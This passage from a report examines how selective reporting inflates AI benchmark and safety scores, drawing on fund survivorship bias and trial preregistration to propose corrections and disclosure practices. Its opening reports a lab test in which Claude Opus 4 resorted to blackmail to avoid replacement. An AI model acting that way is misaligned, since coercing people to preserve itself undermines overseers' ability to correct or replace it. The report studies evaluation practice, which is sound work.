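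The 84% figure also comes from a search for bad behavior. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model had to choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and noted that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as pleading with managers, when it had them. The result shows that Opus 4 was capable of blackmail under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often the model would try blackmail in an ordinary office.

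Comparisons between companies are misleading for a related reason. The number of worrying findings in a lab's system card depends partly on how hard the lab looked. A lab that builds hundreds of scenarios to provoke its model will find more alarming behavior than one that builds ten, even if the two models are equally safe, and a lab that publishes no system card will appear to have no problems.

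## Adjusting published scores from outside the lab

Customers and regulators rarely see the runs behind a release table, but they can correct for selection in several ways. The most reliable is to replace the lab's score with a new one that someone else has measured.

### Testing the released model again

An outside test of the released model removes the luck in a winning score, but such tests are rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for *Evaluation Cards* and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores reported by only one party.

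When a developer and an independent tester both report a score, the developer's tends to be higher. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 such pairs and found that the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese labs.

Selection probably explains only part of the 5.0 points, because many of the paired tests may have used different settings. When records were incomplete, the fellow relied on an AI model to judge whether two setups matched. Incomplete records are normal, and Reuel and colleagues found that for 180 pairings reported by both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test.

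The average may also be a poor guide to a typical pair. SPAR's *How We Built This* gives an example with a gap of 0.2 points and calls it typical of the mean, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. The gaps are skewed towards large values, so a minority of pairs may account for much of the average. Donahue (2026), the fellow who did the work, says in *About This Project* that only 15 of more than 400 benchmarks had enough paired data.

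Epoch AI found much smaller gaps on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. It retested one leading model from each of eight developers, and none of the published scores differed significantly from its own. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so Epoch could easily have missed a 4-point gap in any one model. But averaged over all eight models, the published scores were only 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1 point, so an average inflation of 5 points on this benchmark is very unlikely.

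Testers have few choices to make when running GPQA Diamond, since the questions and possible answers are fixed. They have many more when testing agents. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran both kinds of test on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists the scores DeepSeek reported. The next table shows these scores alongside some of Epoch's pairs.

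| Model | Test | Developer's score | Outside score | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55% | Epoch AI |
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPQA Diamond | 69.8% | 67.0% | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek R1 | GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 71.7% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 90.1% | 90% | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 74% | CAISI |

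Test settings could explain all of DeepSeek's 7-point gap on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI notes that it tends to get lower scores on this test than other testers do, probably because of its prompt, scaffold and limits on computation. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold moved scores on the same test by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch also attributes the 10-point gap in the table's first row to settings.

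Outside testers make mistakes too. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open-weight models returned empty or cut-off answers, and that one ran a model at the same reasoning effort whatever level the tester asked for. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified and the scores rose significantly, so its earlier scores had understated what the models could do.

Testers often check their setup by trying to reproduce a developer's published score, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's GPQA result. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but a tester who keeps adjusting the setup until the scores match will also reproduce any luck in the developer's score. Some of the close agreement on GPQA Diamond may come from such adjustments.

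### Separating settings from selection

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors test a model twice, once with the company's tools and once with a standard setup, and publish both scores. A third test, using the company's tools on new questions, would make the comparison even more useful.

In an invented example, a lab publishes a score of 80%. An auditor gets 78% when repeating the test with the lab's settings, 71% with a standard setup, and 74% with the lab's settings on new questions. The 2 points between 80 and 78 were probably luck in the lab's run. The 7 points between 78 and 71 come from the settings, and a customer who uses the same settings will benefit from them. The 4 points between 78 and 74 suggest that the model or its settings suited the old questions unusually well, through contamination, selection or both. Each difference has sampling error,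 so the auditor would need large tests or repeated runs to be sure of gaps this small.

CAISI came close to taking the first two steps with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. On its other mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt Z.ai supplied and found scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A tester who used a standard prompt might have mistaken that difference for inflation in Z.ai's scores.

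Most outsiders run only the standard setup. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, describes tests that run every model in the same simple scaffold. This is fair for comparing models, but the gap between such a score and the lab's reflects both different settings and the lab's selection of results. Comparing the gaps for several labs partly solves this problem. If an outsider's setup lowers most models by about 5 points and one model by 7, only the extra 2 points need a special explanation. Inflation shared by all the labs would cancel out in this comparison and go unnoticed.

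New questions matter most for old, public benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the test is increasingly contaminated, so rerunning it repeats whatever advantage a model gets from memorization.

Scores can drop sharply on unseen cases. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, thirteen models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the development cases they could work with than on hidden ones. Some of that gap was deliberate, because two of the 21 tasks took their development cases from a different domain. The models' ranking hardly changed, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. A reader who only wants to know which model is better may therefore lose little by using inflated scores, provided the inflation is similar for all the models.

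### Applying a listing date

When nobody has retested a model, a reader can still exclude some of its published scores. Jorion and Schwarz dropped every hedge fund return from before the fund's listing date. Similarly, a reader could count an AI score only if somebody had named the benchmark, and the lab had fixed the model version, before anyone knew the result.

CAISI followed the first half of this rule when it committed to a set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model appeared about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it appeared level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The GPQA score had held up, so the six-month difference probably comes mainly from the choice of tests. Contamination may also play a part, since CAISI's set included two tests with non-public questions.

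CAISI is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor, so its advance commitment makes the result more credible. But one of its charts shows only benchmarks on which DeepSeek lagged behind American models, which reintroduces selection by result. Across all nine benchmarks, DeepSeek scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four, by 5 points or less, and lower on five, three of them by 14 to 17 points.

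A missing benchmark score does not always mean that the model did badly. Z.ai reported no cybersecurity scores for GLM-5.2, yet CAISI judged that the model probably had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any open-weight model at its release.

For most models there is no advance list, but a reader can use the lab's previous announcement as a substitute. Suppose a model leads a competitor by an average of 4 points on 12 benchmarks. Seven of these were in the previous announcement, and the average lead on them is 1.5 points. On the five new ones it is 7.5. The strict rule keeps only the 1.5, and the backfill formula gives the difference:

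(7.5 − 1.5) × 5/12 = 2.5 points

This invented example also shows the rule's weaknesses. If individual leads have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of seven has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the 1.5 is uncertain. The older benchmarks may also be nearly saturated, and the lab may have dropped the ones it did badly on.

Dated model identifiers help readers check that two scores belong to the same version of a model. SemiAnalysis lists a score of 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam for the preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 42.7% for a later version whose name ends in 0813, presumably for August 13. Anyone who compared CAISI's April results with the later version's scores would mistake five points of improvement for inflation. Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources, and only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a snapshot.

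If a model snapshot's date is accurate, test questions written later cannot have influenced the lab's choice of that snapshot. The lab could still have tried several prompts or effort levels on the new questions and reported the best score.

### Guessing how many scores the lab chose from

If neither a fresh test nor a usable date exists, a reader can lower the published score by the inflation that selection would be expected to cause. The formula for the best of N variants becomes

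corrected score = published score − m(N) × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

The earlier example had a 500-question test, a noise level σ of 2.05 points and true differences τ of 1 point. Outsiders usually know the number of questions and can calculate σ from it, but they have to guess N, τ and how much noise the variants share. The table gives the inflation in percentage points under different guesses. The figures are illustrative. The number 27 is how many private variants Singh and colleagues attributed to Meta.

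| Assumption | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 27 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1, no shared noise | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| τ = 0, no shared noise | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| τ = 3, no shared noise | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| τ = 1, half the noise shared | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| τ = 3, half the noise shared | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

A published score of 73.5% could thus correspond to anything from 68.9% to 72.8%, or to 73.5% if the lab ran the test only once. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Subtracting 2.8 points to get a single corrected score of 70.7% would give a result too low for a lab that tested one variant and too high for a lab that tested fifty. A range shows this uncertainty and may still settle a comparison. A competitor with an unselected score of 65% is behind under every assumption in the table, while one with 72% may well be ahead.

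When both labs have selected their scores, much of the inflation cancels out. If one lab chose from 50 variants and the other from 5, the first lab has an undeserved advantage of 2.0 points rather than 4.1, based on the top row of the table.

A reader can also estimate how many tries would be enough to account for a lead. Under the assumptions in the first row, five tries would inflate a score by about 2 points, and about 40 would inflate it by 4. A reader who finds five tries likely and 40 unlikely can dismiss a 2-point lead over an unselected score and take a 4-point lead more seriously.

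Finance has a formal test that works in a similar way. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those extra returns. Anyone who tries many trading strategies on past data will find some with high ratios by luck. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), Bailey and López de Prado compare the winner's ratio with the best one that N worthless strategies should produce:

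deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4) )

SR is the winner's ratio over T periods. SR₀ is the best ratio expected if no strategy had any skill, roughly m(N) times the standard deviation of the ratios across the strategies. γ₃ measures how lopsided the returns are, and γ₄ measures how often extreme returns occur. For a bell curve, they equal 0 and 3. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means luck is a poor explanation for the winner's ratio.

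Suppose a strategy has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.3 over five years, its returns follow a bell curve, and the ratios of all the strategies have a standard deviation of 0.13. The result is 0.99 if the researcher tried only one strategy. It falls to about 0.8 if the strategy was the best of ten and to about 0.5 if it was the best of fifty.

The same reasoning can test whether a new model beats an old one. Suppose the old model's true score is 70% and the new one scored 73.5% on the 500 questions. The equivalent figure is 0.96 for a single variant, but 0.57 for the best of ten variants that are all no better than the old model. This test checks whether there is any improvement, whereas the shrinkage formula estimates how much. Both require the number of variants tried, and Bailey and López de Prado's method also requires the spread of the variants' scores. A lab has this information, but outsiders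 would again have to guess.

### Inferring the missing results

Statisticians who study academic publishing also try to correct for results they cannot see. Journals may prefer statistically significant findings, and Andrews and Kasy published a method in 2019 for estimating how strong that preference is. It uses each result's z-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. If f(z) describes how common each z-value is among all results, and p(z) is the probability that a result with that value gets published, then the published results follow

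g(z) = p(z) f(z) / ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

A computer searches for the p and f that best fit the published results. It can estimate only relative probabilities, for example that significant results are four times as likely to be published as others. In that case, each published nonsignificant result counts four times, to make up for the missing ones.

GPT-6 Astra won or tied 22 of the 27 comparisons in its release table, or 81%. If OpenAI were half as likely to publish a loss as a win or tie, the five published losses would represent ten, and the corrected share would be 22 of 32, or 69%. If it were a quarter as likely, the corrected share would be 22 of 42, or 52%. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the real ones.

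To estimate the probabilities from published results alone, the method assumes that true effects are unrelated to standard errors. Small studies should then find the same effects as large ones on average, so if they report larger effects, the method attributes the difference to missing results. AI benchmarks probably violate this assumption. A benchmark may have only 50 tasks because each one is hard and expensive to write, and a strong model may really have a bigger lead on such tasks.

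The method also needs many comparable results with known standard errors, which a single release table does not provide. Pooling tables from several labs would add data, but it requires assuming that the labs select results in the same way.

Andrews and Kasy's method can also estimate selection by comparing original studies with replications. SPAR's 194 pairs would suit this method only if the outsiders used the same settings as the developers and chose what to retest without regard to the published scores, and it isn't clear that they did either.

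Even with enough data, a selection model corrects only the kind of selection it describes. Yang, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Hedge Fund Performance*, applied Andrews and Kasy's model and several others to 1,019 estimates of hedge fund alpha from 74 studies. They found little sign of selective publication. The average estimate was 0.36% a month before correction, and most corrected figures fell between 0.30% and 0.40%. Yet studies that adjusted their data for survivorship or backfill reported lower alphas. Researchers had apparently published their estimates with little selection, but the funds had chosen which returns to supply. A lab might similarly publish every benchmark it ran but report only the best of five settings for each.

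### Restoring records that stop early

The last method needs partial records of the failures. Allen, Cliff and Meerschaert (2018), in *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard*, looked at 6,660 hedge funds that reported to a database at some point in the ten years to 2016, of which only 882 had complete records. Funds are usually ranked on complete records alone, which ignored 72% of the quarterly returns in this sample.

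Allen and colleagues assume that when a fund closes, its investors move their money to another fund available at the time. Since nobody knows which one, they make a copy of the closed fund's record for each alternative and attach that alternative's later returns. If there are 23 alternatives, each copy gets 1/23 of the weight of a surviving fund. If an alternative also closes, they can repeat the process.

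A simpler method fills the gap with the average return of all the remaining funds. This gives about the same median, but it makes the closed funds look too much alike, because they all get the same later returns.

| Annual return over ten years | Complete records only | Gap filled with the average | Gap filled with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund at the edge of the top tenth | 11.2% | 7.8% | 9.7% |
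| Median fund | 5.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Fund at the edge of the bottom tenth | 1.3% | −0.1% | −3.0% |

Correcting for survivorship bias lowered the median return by 1.9 points and the 10th-percentile return by 4.3 points, so the bias had hidden more of the downside risk than of the typical result.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a closed fund's record is a training run that engineers stopped early. In an invented example, three runs finish with scores of 60, 66 and 78%, an average of 68%. Engineers stopped a fourth halfway, when it scored 40%. The other three gained 10, 14 and 24 points after their halfway points, so the method gives the fourth run three equally weighted possible final scores of 50, 54 and 64%. Including the fourth run lowers the average to 65%.

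The 65% result depends on assuming that the stopped run would have improved as much as the others. It is too high if engineers stopped the run because it was no longer learning, and may be too low if the run was doing badly only temporarily. The assumption is easier to defend for funds, because investors can move their remaining money into another fund and earn its returns. Engineers can give a stopped run's computing time to another run, but they can't learn from this how the first one would have ended.

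Outsiders also need a model's scores from before the lab stopped training it. Meta published some for Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still training, but partial scores from one model are not enough to estimate how a lab's abandoned models would have performed.

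## Disclosure practices that would reduce the biases

Outsiders who want to correct a published score have to guess how many candidates the lab tried, how much the candidates' scores varied and which tests the lab left out. The lab has most of this information and could publish enough that outsiders wouldn't have to guess. But each kind of disclosure reduces only some of the biases.

| Practice | What it corrects | What can remain |
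|---|---|---|
| Registering tests, settings and thresholds in advance | Backfill bias, because the lab can't choose them to suit the scores | The lab may register tests it expects to do well on |
| Counting all the variants, checkpoints and prompts tried | Nothing directly, but readers can estimate the incubation bias | A count doesn't show how much the candidates differed |
| Publishing every result, or the spread of results | Survivorship and incubation bias among the tests the lab ran | Contamination, and runs that the lab never recorded |
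| Naming a fixed identifier for the tested model | Confusion between the tested version and the released one | The score may still be the best of many |
| Retesting on new questions after choosing a model | Luck in the winning score | A favorable choice of benchmarks |
| Explaining dropped tests and giving a last score | Survivorship bias among benchmarks | The lab may look for faults mainly in tests it does badly on |

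### Registering tests before running them

To register a test, a lab files a dated plan that it cannot alter. The plan specifies the benchmark, prompt, settings, number of attempts and scoring method. The filing date works like a hedge fund's listing date, because the lab commits to the plan before it knows the result.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a step-by-step procedure for AI tests. Evaluators settle the goals, design and plan of a test, register the plan, and only then run the test. They may change the plan afterward if they document and justify each change. Carro and colleagues point out that recent system cards from the largest labs give little information about why the labs chose certain benchmarks or whether they ran others.

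Labs need to register safety thresholds too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives the example of a lab that registers a limit with an outside body in advance. A score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. If the model then scores 63%, the lab cannot decide that 65% would have been a fairer limit. Mowshowitz could not tell what score would have put Claude Mythos 5.2 over the higher threshold for biological risk, but he would have known if a limit had been registered.

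Researchers can register a test before the model comes out. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses this approach to guard against p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The researchers first ran two tasks on 14 existing models, with 11 configurations each. On March 25, 2026, they registered the whole protocol, including a rule for which future models would count. The first eligible model was Grok 4.20, and they used five later ones to check whether the result held up. A beta version of Grok 4.20 had been available since February, so it was not entirely new, but they registered the protocol before testing the model.

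There is little direct evidence of how much registration helps in AI. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), machine-learning researchers tried a short registration template in a practice exercise and were then interviewed. Several might have misjudged how well their models would do on new data if they had not kept to the plan. This suggests the problem is common, but interviews cannot measure the size of the error. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a safety study that registered its plan, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety testing.

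Labs can also get around registration by leaving out results they registered. In the earlier example of two equally good labs, one ran 20 benchmarks and published the 10 that suited its model best, which gave it a false lead of 2.3 points. Registering all 20 would not have prevented this if the lab could still leave out the other 10. A registry therefore has to show every plan a lab files and flag any result not published by a set date. Labs would then have less reason to file vague or trivial plans, since each one would create a duty to report.

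A lab that wants to keep its plan secret from competitors can publish a hash of it, a short code calculated from the document. When the lab later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. But a lab could publish hashes of ten different plans and release only the one that worked out. To detect this, readers would need to see all ten hashes listed under the lab's name.

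Registration also takes time. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for mandatory registration in AI research, cites evidence that registering can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers still recommend it. A lab close to a release could limit the work by registering only the scores it plans to advertise and the thresholds for its safety decisions. Its engineers could still run other tests, as long as nobody later presented those exploratory scores as planned results.

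### Counting what the lab tried

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) urges journals and conferences to have reviewers ask how many configurations researchers tested. The results tables that labs publish with model releases don't go through reviewers, so a lab would have to volunteer the number.

A disclosure standard would also have to define which scores count. A lab that tests eight variants of a model with three prompts each has 24 scores to choose from. Another lab might run a short automated test on a checkpoint every hour, producing thousands of scores it would never consider publishing. The useful number is how many scores the lab could have published for a given benchmark under the model's name. Without a rule like this, a lab could make its count meaningless by including trivial runs, or define a "try" so narrowly that it reported only one.

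Even an accurate count of the variants tested can mislead readers, because luck accounts for more of the top-scoring variant's lead when the variants are nearly identical. Labs can solve most of this problem by publishing the spread of the scores along with the count.

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of how scaffolds affect a model's safety, shows how researchers can publish a range of results. The main analysis covered 18 combinations of choices about which benchmarks and models to include and how to treat answers the software could not read. A separate exploratory analysis covered 384 combinations of nine choices. The researchers found that the scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent effect of a scaffold on safety, which a reader could not tell from a single combination.

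A disclosure such as "24 scores with a standard deviation of 1.8 points" reveals very little, because it does not describe any of the variants a lab built. Labs may still object that the number of variants is a trade secret, since a competitor could learn something from it about their budget or methods. The number of abandoned training runs is more sensitive, and a lab might reasonably show it only to an auditor.

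A more serious objection is that labs might test less so they have less to disclose. The loss from running fewer capability tests would be modest, since choosing the best variant in the earlier ten-variant example gained only about 0.7 points of real ability. But if labs ran fewer safety tests, they could release a model with a dangerous flaw that nobody had found.

Retesting removes much of this incentive for capability scores, because a lab that publishes only the score from a fresh test has no reason to be embarrassed about a high count. Safety tests need a further measure, such as a minimum set that every lab must run. Readers would also have to stop treating a long list of discovered problems as proof that a model is unsafe.

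### A one-page disclosure

The following page is for an invented model called Heron 2. All the details and numbers are made up.

| Item | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| Model tested | heron-2-2026-10-05, the same version that customers get under that name, with a code calculated from its contents |
| Training | Three full-scale training runs, one of them abandoned halfway; eight variants built from the other two |
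| Registered tests | Twelve benchmarks, named on March 2 before training began; settings registered on October 6; all twelve results in the appendix |
| Software repair, before choosing a variant | 24 scores on 500 tasks (eight variants, three prompts each): lowest 66.7%, average 70.1%, highest 73.6%, standard deviation 1.8 points |
| Software repair, after choosing a variant | 71.0% on 500 new tasks, standard error 2.0 points, from the only run; this is the advertised score |
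| Settings | One attempt per task at medium effort, the default for customers |
| Virology questions | 54% for the highest-scoring version and 49% for the released one; registered limit for stricter safeguards, 60% |
| Deception | 4 cases in 1,000 new test conversations with the released version |
| Competing models | Tested by the company on the same new tasks, with the same prompt and one attempt |
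| Tests dropped since Heron 1 | One school mathematics test, now too easy; Heron 1 scored 97% and Heron 2 scored 98% |
| Changes to the plan | Grading software repaired on October 9; every model regraded, with both sets of scores in the appendix |
| Details withheld | The virology prompts and the settings of the abandoned training run; an outside auditor has seen both |

If the company had skipped the new tasks and published only the 24 scores, a reader could still have corrected the winning score. If about half the noise in each score is shared with the others, the noise that can affect the ranking is 1.45 points, a variance of 2.1. The variance of the 24 scores is 1.8², or 3.24, so about 65% of the winner's 3.5-point lead over the average is luck. Subtracting about 2.3 points from 73.6% gives 71.3%, close to the 71.0% that the company measured on new tasks. The reader needs the average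 and spread of the scores for this calculation, but not the number of scores.

The company could still have favored the kinds of test that suit its models, because it knew how Heron 1 had done on the twelve benchmarks when it named them in March. CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro by choosing the benchmarks itself.

Most of the disclosure page would take little work if the company's software recorded every run. Running the fresh test once after 24 earlier runs adds about 4% to the computing cost, but writing 500 new tasks could cost far more. A cheaper option is to split an existing test in half at the start, use one half to choose the variant, and report that variant's score on the other. The standard error would rise from 2.0 to 2.9 points, and the company would have to keep the second half hidden until it had chosen the variant.

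### What existing standards ask for

Several groups have proposed standard forms for reporting AI tests. None of the four described here requires reporting the total number of tries, though STREAM comes closest.

STREAM has 28 criteria, refined after consultation with 23 outside experts. A report must state which version of the model the lab tested and whether customers get that version. To get full credit, a lab that tested only an earlier version must estimate how much its capabilities differ from those of the released version. OpenAI's card for o1, which covered an earlier checkpoint, would have needed such an estimate.

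The report must also state how many runs produced the published figure, but it doesn't have to mention any others. The makers of Heron 2 could have met this criterion by publishing the winning score of 73.6% and writing "one run", without mentioning the other 23. Another criterion partly closes this gap by requiring the lab to publish results from major variations in the test conditions that matter for safety, such as different safeguards or tools, or to state that it tried none. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage cherry-picking.

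STREAM also allows a lab to leave out details that could help someone build a weapon, provided the lab shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. The counts in the table include criteria that a report met only in part.

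| Model | Test or tests | Applicable criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

Every report failed the same seven criteria. For example, none stated concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusion about the model. STREAM came out after the reports, so the companies could not have followed it. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, which created a risk of unfair scoring. To reduce that risk, they had two people assess most tests independently and sent the results to the companies for comment.

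Reed and colleagues also show how much the choice of test version can matter. On a single-answer version of a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which models had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's report came out before SecureBio published its recommended method, so the choice of version was probably not deliberate, but readers of the report would have missed the improvement.

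*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter form that lists the benchmarks, the scoring method and the type of prompt, along with any safety tests and outside risk assessments. One sample card, for a small Qwen model, has "N.A" in every safety field, so a reader can see at once what is missing. The form has no field for the number of tries.

Reuel and colleagues' similarly named Evaluation Cards collect results from existing sources. Their database has a field for a link to a registered plan, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some tests may still have been registered, because the database can only pick up what its sources record. More worrying, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made before and during a test to other records, such as registries, because a form full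 of questions that can't be answered from published documents would discourage people from using it.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database with one record for each run. Contributors cannot overwrite an accepted record and must add corrections separately, so conflicting results stay visible. For example, the database keeps two MMLU scores for the same Llama model, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different testing software.

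If a lab submitted every run to Batzner and colleagues' database, readers could count them and calculate the spread of results themselves. But contributions are voluntary, and a lab could submit only its best run. Batzner and colleagues also accept incomplete records so that they can include older results, which makes the database larger but puts little pressure on labs to fill in the gaps.

### Evidence from funds and clinical trials

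In Malkiel and Saha's figures, survivorship bias was about three times as large for hedge funds, which choose whether to report, as for mutual funds, which have to. The figures imply that closed funds carried about half the weight in the hedge fund average and about a quarter in the mutual fund average, which explains much of the gap. The difference can't be credited to mandatory filing, because the researchers knew about the closed funds in both cases and calculated the effect of leaving them out.

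Filing also preserves the records that researchers need to correct the average. Investment companies still incubated mutual funds, but Evans could use the filings to trace the failures. A complete archive of AI test runs might similarly let researchers work out how much of each lab's best score was luck, even if labs went on advertising those scores.

Clinical trials offer stronger evidence that registration can change what people publish. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials that the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012 to test drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main thing the trial set out to measure, compared with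 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers who register a trial there must name its primary outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials still found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without registration, researchers could have presented such a result as the main finding.

But Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods rather than running an experiment, and other things changed between them. They checked two alternative explanations. The proportion of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo had stayed about the same, and industry funding made no difference to the chance of a positive result. They could not rule out other explanations. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments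 first. Registration may well have caused part of the drop, but the data do not show how much.

The drop of 49 percentage points therefore does not show how far AI scores would fall. But the idea of a primary outcome might also apply to AI benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's release table has 40 rows, and OpenAI could emphasize any of them. If a lab named three headline benchmarks before it finished training a model, readers would know which rows to take most seriously.

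Competition for users does not seem to produce full disclosure by itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation for the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Almost all had a model card, but only 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. The amount of detail depended mainly on the developer and was almost unrelated to the number of downloads. The researchers measured detail crudely, by counting safety-related keywords, but some relation would probably have appeared if users rewarded careful documentation.

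### Evaluators inside the labs

An outside tester with access only to the model can run a fresh test but cannot count the candidates the lab rejected. According to OpenAI, outside organizations have tested early checkpoints of its models since GPT-4. Charnock and colleagues note that such testers often get little technical information, and they distinguish access to a lab's own test results from access to its model. Stable access to the same version also lets others repeat a lab's runs, which makes it harder for the lab to publish only its best ones without being detected.

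In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot block the METR staff's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

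People in these positions could see abandoned variants and unpublished scores, if their agreements with the lab allow it. But the lab's rights over what they publish can reintroduce selection bias. Suppose evaluators write up ten reassuring findings and ten worrying ones. The lab removes four of the worrying ones because they describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and publishes the rest. The proportion of worrying findings falls from 50% to 37.5%, even if every removal was justified.

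Delays can also bias the public record. If a lab asks for extra time mainly when a report is unfavorable, favorable reports will tend to reach the public first. When a lab releases a new model every two months, a report published three months late describes a model the lab has already replaced. Giving every report the same delay, whatever its findings, would remove this bias.

When a report has redactions, it helps if the evaluator briefly states whether the omitted material mattered to its conclusions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had to approve any confidential information METR disclosed. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, it left out nothing important to its conclusions.

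METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses a risk report from Anthropic. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and it tried to mark each conclusion that relied on confidential evidence. METR (2026) also published its original review alongside the updated one and listed the differences, so readers could check what had changed.

A lab could also share its test records confidentially with an auditor. The lab's software would automatically copy every run to the auditor, who would publish a few facts, such as how many scores the lab had to choose from, whether the advertised score came from a fresh test, and how many results the lab had withheld. This would protect trade secrets and dangerous details while giving readers most of what they need to correct a score.

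The auditor would see only the runs recorded in the log. An engineer could try twenty prompts on another computer and enter only the best one in the official system. Auditors could look for this by comparing the log with records of computer use and by interviewing staff, but they would probably miss some small tests. They would also need to be independent of the lab that pays them and careful not to pass one client's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards from other industries, including temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements.

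Most AI companies would be starting with little internal auditing in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve companies and gave seven of them zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies may have auditors that their policies do not mention.

### What the law requires

Companies can show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must send the EU AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. The report must describe how the company ran and scored its tests, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare across versions and settings. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the company cannot show only flattering examples.

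These duties come closer to the disclosure for Heron 2 than most system cards do, but they do not require a count of everything the company tried. The public may see only a summary. The Code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, a standard that Charnock and colleagues criticize as too vague.

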